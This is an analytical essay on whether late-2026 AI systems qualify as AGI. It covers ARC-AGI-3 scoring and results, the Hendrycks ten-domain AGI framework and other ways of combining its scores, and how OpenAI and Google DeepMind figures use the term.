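A system that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the median person can get a little extra, up to a limit. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a system can think for any length of time between moves.

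A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted so that later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. A system that matched people on the first two levels, took twice as many actions on the third and then got stuck would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. The final result is the average over all the games.

This scoring heavily penalizes slow learners. A system that won every game with three times as many actions as people would score 11%. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A system that could win every game but always needed six times as many actions as people would score zero, the same as a system that learned nothing. A score near zero shows that a system doesn't learn these games at anything like human speed, but it doesn't by itself show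 that the system isn't general.

The early models don't seem to have scored low because they won the games slowly, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score when ARC-AGI-3 launched, at 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the model's makers wrote that it could barely play the games.

### How well people do

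ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true because about ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them completed. The claim means that each game can be completed by some people, not that a typical person can complete them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest, though most of the others got more than halfway through. The players were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they completed. Testers asked them to finish up after about 20 minutes on a game, so some might have won with more time.

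The human standard in the formula is higher than it first appears, because h includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI's researchers estimated from the records of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best scores rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months. The table combines figures from several ARC Prize publications, including the *Results* page, with figures reported by Faisal. All the figures are for private games.

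| Model | Month (2026) | Standard test software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

After every move, the standard software discards any reasoning that a model leaves out of its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and in a long game could no longer see its earlier moves. After OpenAI's researchers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

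ARC Prize uses the standard software because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. But the software that preserves reasoning is probably better for comparing models with people. People had no notepads, but a person who has just realised that the blue square is a door still remembers it after the next move.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this test. He rules out software made specially for the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason. Researchers at Duke University built software to help models with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game the score was 0%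 with or without it. The software helped with some games without making the model better at learning new ones.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could win the games. Instead, once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as people do.

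Even the 62.7% with the standard software was probably better than the average tester would have done, because the average tester's estimated 48% was for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games with the better settings, which was below the average tester. OpenAI's best model seems to have gone from below average to well above it in about two months. That same summer, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, although it was worse than the average member of the public at a simple puzzle game.

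People still cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game.

Marcus thought that robust AI would need machinery for manipulating symbols, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that neural networks can learn to use symbols without it. While playing, Astra invented a compact, algebra-like shorthand in its notes for the objects in a game, the rules and the moves it planned to make. This suggests that Marcus was right that symbols are useful, but it also supports the view that nobody has to build them in.

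### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it repeated this when it announced Astra's results. The games are small, always respond to the same moves in the same way, and have fixed goals. A job in a hospital or an office has none of these features. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

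ARC Prize's position was fairly consistent, though some readers may suspect that it changed the standard after a machine had met it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that Chollet thought any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, which isn't the same as reaching it. The later caution fits a little awkwardly with the human study's statement that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", but a few dozen puzzle games are only a small sample of what humans can learn.

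A high score is also weaker evidence of general learning if the model has practised on hundreds of similar games. A company could generate thousands of such games and train its model on them, so that the private games were no longer really new to it. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used the puzzles' own numbering for colours, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to reduce this risk, and its analysis of Astra doesn't mention any similar evidence of such training.

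The scoring also counts only the experience a system gets inside a game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes earlier experience, and Astra had an enormous amount of that from its training. The test shows that Astra can learn a new game with less exploration than most people need. It doesn't answer Bach's objection, because it doesn't measure how much data Astra needed to become such a good learner. People also start with years of experience, often including video games, but they have read far less text than a model learns from.

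ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027. Faisal describes it as a test of whether AI can create new ideas, so it should be closer to what Goertzel is asking for.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

If two people agree about everything a system can and can't do but disagree about whether it has general intelligence, they are probably using the term differently, and another test of the system won't settle the disagreement.

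According to ARC Prize, Meta's October 2026 model Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the original grid puzzles but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could call it general because it will attempt almost any request put into words. Chollet could accept the same scores and say it has little general intelligence because it is so poor at learning unfamiliar games. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's disagreement with Morris and colleagues was also mostly about what counts as general, since both sides knew that the models of 2023 made mistakes in arithmetic.

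It makes sense to call a system like this generally competent and to describe its level separately. Anyone who prefers Chollet's meaning can say that the same system has wide skills but a limited ability to acquire new ones.

Other disagreements are about facts. Chen and colleagues' claim that AI has reached human level could be false even if everyone agreed on what "general" means, because it depends on how models compare with a stated group of people. Bach's objection is also factual if it is a prediction that systems trained on huge amounts of data will fail where examples are scarce. ARC-AGI-3 alone doesn't show whether Astra's quick learning would carry over to work with unclear goals and changing rules. An employer could test this by giving Astra and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for a month, with the same instructions, and counting how many corrections each needed.

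## Are the AI systems of 2026 general but below human level?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are general by most definitions, but "below human level" describes them poorly. They have solved mathematical problems that people worked on for generations, yet the best scores on some tests of office work are still under 60%. The description fitted better in 2023, when the models were weak at most tasks they were given.

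### Wide but mostly weak

In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Bard and similar models as Emerging AGI. Those models could fairly be called "sub-human-level general AI" if compared with skilled adults, though they were general mainly across written tasks. A later assessment gave GPT-4 a score of zero for handling images or sound.

By early 2026 the models' abilities were much less even. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd rated them as superhuman at reading and recalling information, and as expert at programming tasks that take several hours. Todd also thought they were worse than almost all humans at some fairly ordinary tasks, such as arranging for a contractor to decorate a bathroom, piloting a drone, or running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam the model.

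It is hard to give a system like this a single level. The definition of sub-human-level general AI requires the system to be worse than the comparison group at *most* tasks, so two testers who agree on all the facts can reach different results by counting tasks differently. A tester who divides mathematics into twenty tasks and treats "managing a long project" as one will probably find that the system is superhuman at most tasks. Another tester could divide project management into twenty tasks and find that the system is worse than the comparison group at most tasks.

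### Ten domains and a score of 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It avoids an arbitrary list of tasks by taking its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, in which psychologists sorted human mental abilities into broad groups based on more than a century of test results. The paper scores AI systems in ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

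| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
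| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework divides each domain into smaller parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, it gives four points for working out an underlying rule, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on working out rules and one on adapting. The framework is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam, so testers can choose the best questions available and grade the answers by hand. Two careful testers might give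 the same model slightly different totals.

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. This domain covers everyday tasks, such as remembering the name of someone met yesterday or laying out a balance sheet according to a rule discussed earlier in the week. Neither model could do them to any appreciable extent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction.

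Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving the model a long record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. They argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities. Many college graduates would presumably lose marks on calculus or musical judgment, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it was 57% as able as a typical graduate.

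The score also has a ceiling. A model that can do all the listed mathematics gets 10% for mathematics, even if it can also prove famous theorems. This makes sense for measuring how much of the human range a system covers, but the total can't show whether the system is superhuman at anything.

These figures are out of date. The framework's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have published a score for any later model. Scores on other measures have risen a good deal since then. On the capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released ten months later, scores 162.5. The index can show that models improved, but not how many of the 43 points GPT-5 missed on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework newer models would earn.

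Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, expects the rest to come from ordinary research and engineering (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had increased his confidence in that forecast.

### Should every domain count the same?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that equal weights are not neutral, because they imply that all ten abilities matter equally. Under equal weights, a zero for speed lowers the score by ten points, the same as a zero for memory storage. But a slow system can still learn and reason, given time, while a system that can't keep anything it learns can never build on experience, even if it is quick and knowledgeable.

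Reynolds suggested giving more weight to abilities that are more closely tied to general intelligence in people, or that other abilities depend on. One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, and 6% to speed. It reduces the weight of memory storage to 7%. Applying these weights to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. The new weights therefore raise the score of a model with no lasting memory, which is awkward because the proposal began with that problem. Reynolds said that the weights were only a starting point and that testers should report both totals.

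The domains have equal weight, but a weakness in handling images can lower a model's score in several of them. Vision and hearing are worth ten points each, and eight of the ten points for working memory also depend on images, sound or both. At least 28 of the 100 points therefore need more than text, before counting the speed tests that involve looking, listening or moving a pointer. Those speed tests are why both models got only 3% for speed, although they read and write far faster than people.

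Another difficulty is that adding the points may not be valid. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a five-point gain on a legal score need not represent the same amount of improvement as a five-point gain on a mathematical score, even when both use the same scale. The sum can still be a useful summary, but a score of 57% doesn't show that researchers had done 57% of the work needed to build AGI.

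Psychologists face a similar problem with IQ, but a single number is more useful for people because human abilities tend to go together, and in rich countries IQ often predicts success at school and work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns against assuming the same of AI, whose abilities "aren't bundled in the same way". For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and reading but didn't remember the previous day, whereas a person who scores well on both almost certainly would.

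One clear advantage of the theory behind the ten domains is that nobody designed it to reach a verdict on AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it for this, but notes that the people applying it to machines still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be seriously impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score.

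### An average, a minimum and a count

The method for combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas a minimum ignores everything except the worst domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used a family of formulas that runs from one to the other:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, each out of 100;
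- p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lower values of p give low scores more weight. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50 when p is 1, 30 when p is 0 and 18 when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches 10, the lower of the two scores.

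Fourati's own measure is the average result as p goes from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table. Fourati supports the lower figure of 24% by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason to expect percentages on different tests to match.

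The 24% also depends on how the calculation handles zeros. A single zero should make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati's calculation replaces each zero with, in effect, a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth of full marks instead would raise it to about 39%. No test could distinguish between two scores that small, so the large difference in the result is a good reason not to take the exact score seriously.

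Fourati's wider point doesn't depend on that number. The easiest way to see the point is to apply several simple methods to the published profiles and to a case Fourati also considers, an imaginary GPT-5 whose only improvement is a score of 30% for memory storage.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros left as zeros | 0% | 0% | 54% |
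| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Domains with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5's average score was more than halfway to the human standard and far above GPT-4's. Both models' lowest domain score was zero. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two domains, mathematics and reading and writing. Giving GPT-5 some memory would barely change its average and wouldn't change the number of domains with full marks, but it would greatly raise the geometric mean of its scores.

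None of these methods is correct for every purpose. A personal assistant needs long-term storage, but a translator who never has to remember a previous client doesn't, so the average might predict the quality of the translator's work quite well. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives a legal example, in which skill with numbers doesn't make up for citing a source that nobody can find. An employer would do better to look at the few domains the job needs than at any total.

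### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra covered

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was much stronger than GPT-5, and some executives soon said that AGI had arrived. A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research group linked to the AGI conferences, compared Astra's published results with the tests for AGI that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the position that no such test is generally accepted.

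The proposed tests of generality vary widely. They include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and a coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Other researchers have used Atari games, robots, self-driving cars and automated science experiments.

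Astra had direct results for only some of this. It had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had tested it on mathematics, programming, browsing, computer use, security and office work. The AGI Society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. It also said nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

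According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the AGI Society sorted the evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities with no comparable evidence. It concluded that the published evidence didn't yet justify calling Astra AGI. This conclusion covers only what people had tested, so Astra could have been excellent at several of the untested tasks.

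Diario TI also reports that the research firm Forrester looked at much the same system and called it an early form of competent AGI. Forrester judged it by whether it could learn, collaborate and build tools, but acknowledged that its learning lasted only for a session and that it was still an unreliable collaborator. The first limit resembles GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. If Forrester is right, the largest gap in the 2025 profile remained almost a year later, although the models had improved greatly in other ways.

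### Research mathematics and office work

Two of Astra's results look especially odd together. OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level tier of Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, AutomationBench tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps, not just answer a question about it.

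The mathematics score can safely be called superhuman, though it is less clear that the office-work score is sub-human. The published comparison gives no human score for Tier 4, but most adults could not begin a research-level problem, and few mathematicians know enough to solve such problems across many specialities.

The reported AutomationBench results don't show whether Astra is below human level, because they don't include a human score either. Astra's 41.4% would be well below human level if office workers scored 90% under the same conditions, but above it if they scored 30%. The score does suggest that a person would still have to finish or check a lot of the work, which matters to an employer but doesn't establish that the person would have done better.

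Two other results in Business Standard's report also don't show how Astra compares with people. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3%. These figures show that the models are getting better and faster at ordinary computer work, though Astra is still far from perfect.

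ARC-AGI-3 is more useful for that question because hundreds of members of the public tried its games. But it covers only a small part of what people can do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that it measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for something called "general".

Outside the benchmarks, the strongest evidence of superhuman ability is in mathematics. Faisal reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list several other results, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI proof settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of the speed-up quantum computers can offer. Lean,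 a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified that proof.

Some of the programming work was also very large. Genewein and colleagues mention AI translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafting fixes for them. These examples count against Todd's claim that AI does worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, at least in programming. Programming differs from a project like decorating a bathroom because a system can quickly check its work by running the code.

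These achievements came from more than one system. An unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could verify. The AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with what several have done. Generality is a property of a single system, so a list of the year's best results can make "AI" look more general than any model people can use. The AGI Society's comparison could instead understate how general AI is in late 2026, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

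### From "general but weak" to "not general enough"

In 2023, Morris and colleagues thought the leading models were general enough for AGI but performed too poorly on most tasks. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein and colleagues instead say that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Legg is an author of both papers.

It would be easy to conclude that models became stronger and narrower. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that they became stronger and broader:

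| Domains in which the model scored | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any marks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| At least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5 was more general than GPT-4 at every pass mark, but people's standard for "general" also seems to have risen. When models did most things badly, attempting a task at all was impressive, and their obvious fault was the quality of the results. Once they did many things better than experts, their remaining weaknesses stood out, and it became natural to call a system with those weaknesses "not general enough".

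Hendrycks and colleagues had already used the newer wording in October 2025, when they described AI systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. At that time, GPT-5 fell short of their standard in eight of the ten domains, so it could also fairly be called sub-human-level general AI if compared with people who had mastered all ten.

The same description is hard to defend for the best systems of late 2026 when they are compared with typical adults. These systems are better than most people at mathematics, programming, recalling facts and learning unfamiliar puzzle games, and probably at most tasks that a person can finish at a keyboard in an afternoon. The comparison with skilled workers is less certain, because few tests of whole jobs include scores from people who do those jobs. A new bookkeeper can usually remember a correction several days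 later, but if Forrester's assessment is right, Astra had to be given the correction again.

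## How do AI companies and their researchers use the labels?

AI companies mostly name their current products by function, as models, assistants or agents, and use "AGI" for a goal. In September 2026, however, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. Google DeepMind's co-founder disagreed, and colleagues at the same company sometimes contradicted each other. Their statements are easier to compare when each is examined for which tasks the system must do, which people it must match or beat, and how others could check the claim.

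### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's charter, adopted in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That month, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the aim as making machines smarter than people. The charter's definition was still on OpenAI's website in 2026.

The definition is strict in some ways. A system has to outperform people, not just match them, and has to work with little supervision. "Economically valuable work" also includes cooking, nursing and plumbing, so a program without a robot body could outperform everyone at office work and still not meet the definition if most work is physical. The definition is also loose in one way, because "systems" is plural, so many narrow programs could perhaps meet it together, as with Nilsson's employment test.

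OpenAI did not specify which workers the systems must outperform or how to measure "most". Suppose a small economy has three engineers who earn $200,000 each and seven cleaners who earn $50,000 each. A system that outperforms only the engineers covers 63% of the pay but 30% of the workers, so it would be AGI if "most" is measured by pay but fall well short if it is measured by number of workers.

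OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a shorter definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. A very intelligent system that needed a person to approve every step might meet this definition but not the charter's.

Journalists covering the same product launch in September 2026 used different definitions of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave the "generally smarter" definition, while Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* gave the one in OpenAI's charter. Fortune (2026) recalled a stricter one, in which AGI can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans.

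OpenAI's recent writing doesn't settle which is right. The charter uses "AGI" 12 times. In *Our principles*, a statement published in April, OpenAI's chief executive used it twice without defining it (Altman, 2026). He also wrote of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and of the danger that a few companies might control "superintelligence", but he didn't explain how the three terms were related.

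### A scale without a place for AGI

OpenAI shared a more gradual set of labels, a scale of five levels, with its employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to show it to investors later, according to PYMNTS.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting for a user |
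| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent things |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

OpenAI put itself at level 1 and thought it was close to level 2. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described the scale as five levels of AGI. By that description, the chatbots of 2024 would be a weak form of AGI, much like "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale, since OpenAI hadn't marked it at any level.

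Altman seems to have seen this as an advantage. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said in January 2025 that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, and that he hoped the scale would show progress more specifically than a yes-or-no answer.

Level 1 is OpenAI's closest term to sub-human-level general AI, since the chatbots of 2024 could attempt a very wide range of tasks but did many of them badly. However, "chatbot" describes how people use a system, not how well it performs, so the word also applies to a program as limited as ELIZA.

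The five levels don't form a single scale either. Level 2 compares a system with educated people, level 3 depends on how long it can work, and level 5 compares it with large groups. A system could therefore reach a higher level before mastering a lower one. For example, GPT-6 Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which sounds like level 4, but did much worse on AutomationBench, whose long office processes are closer to level 3.

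### Altman's changing answers

For about two years, Altman has predicted AGI while playing down its importance. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as Alex Heath reported for The Verge. He expected the world to go on much as before, with a long period between AGI and superintelligence.

The following month, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. Futurism observed that this claim fitted the company's case for raising more money and computing power. The same month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview. Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025) reports that he told people to calm down when a rumour spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", as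 reprinted in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025).

Altman's remarks in July 2026 were harder to reconcile. He said on one podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. The singularity usually means the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and starts improving too quickly for people to predict or control. On another podcast, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. These claims conflict on the usual meanings of the terms, because AI would have to reach human-level intelligence before it could surpass it.

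In August Altman told *TIME* that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, who led the company's research, estimated that it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that nobody has a scale for measuring this, so the figure is only an internal estimate. When another interviewer asked Altman about AGI a few days later, he said it was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

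These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because a person can think a word has no agreed meaning and still have a private meaning for it. Infobae reports that Altman considers the ability to invent important new things especially close to what AGI means. But he didn't name an invention that would be enough, so only he will be able to decide whether his prediction came true when the year ends.

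### Brockman's "floor"

In the spring of 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already been achieved. Brockman said in the interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that he was "basically like 70-80% there". He called current AI "very jagged" because it was superhuman at many tasks, such as writing code, but still struggled with some basic things that people can do.

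Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be jagged, but with a "floor" high enough that it could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer. This amounts to defining AGI by a system's worst results, much like the method that counts a system's lowest score as its overall score, although "almost any" allows a few failures.

He also told Kantrowitz that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%, and that this had changed how people worked. That share can rise a lot without any improvement in a model's worst results. An assistant that now does 80 tasks out of 100 instead of 20 may still fail at something as basic as remembering yesterday's instructions.

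The small difference between Brockman's 70 to 80% and Chen's 80% a few months later doesn't show that OpenAI had made little progress. Brockman himself said that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than a science. Neither man explained how he reached his number, and they may have had different endpoints in mind.

Elsewhere in the interview, Brockman used AGI more loosely. He said ChatGPT would become a "personal AGI" that knows its user's goals, and that a new app would let people experience the power of AGI, by which he meant generality. He also described AGI as one technology that covers speech, images and text, and agreed with Kantrowitz that this was the "G" in AGI. OpenAI could already sell AGI in this looser sense, although it was still 20 or 30% short of building AGI in the stricter sense.

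### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. He said people might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

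In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reprints an exchange in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A claim to have achieved AGI in that sense is almost impossible to test, whereas researchers could investigate whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

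Brockman was a little more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will say, and a survey could check it. It could also come true because people relaxed their standards, even if the models stayed the same.

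Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a system that keeps learning. Brockman replied that he cared only whether the system could learn from its user and adapt, not whether its memory was inside the model or in notes that the model wrote and read back. OpenAI's researchers had expected to need models that could take in an extremely long text at once, but he said that writing things down had gone "unreasonably far".

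Hendrycks and colleagues would probably disagree, since they consider very long contexts a workaround that hides the lack of real memory. Brockman seems right that it shouldn't matter where a memory is stored, since many people rely on a diary. But the notes have to work, and they haven't if an assistant writes down a correction on Monday and still makes the mistake on Thursday.

OpenAI described the product more plainly to customers than to reporters. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it a "model" and "a new generation of intelligence", and lists what it is good at. Stratechery's interviewer found the announcement very matter-of-fact compared with those of OpenAI's competitors, and asked Brockman whether describing AI as a tool was marketing or a belief. Brockman said OpenAI thinks carefully about whether to describe AI as a person or a tool because it wants people to stay in charge.

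The launch material also gave no GDPval score for Astra, though OpenAI released many other scores, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the OpenAI test closest to the charter's definition. It covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's. As Tech Trenches concedes, a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, and the missing score doesn't prove that it isn't. The tasks are single pieces of work, not jobs that last for months, but a GDPval score would still have been better evidence about Astra's ability to work than a perfect score on puzzle games.

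### Different answers at Google

Google DeepMind's researchers have written more precise definitions than OpenAI's executives. Morris and colleagues stated a percentile and a comparison group for almost every level on their grid, and Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's public definition is less precise. According to CNA's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, without specifying which humans to compare it with.

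In September 2026, Shane Legg, who helped write both papers, responded to the claims from OpenAI and Nvidia by telling the newspaper that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI. He was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

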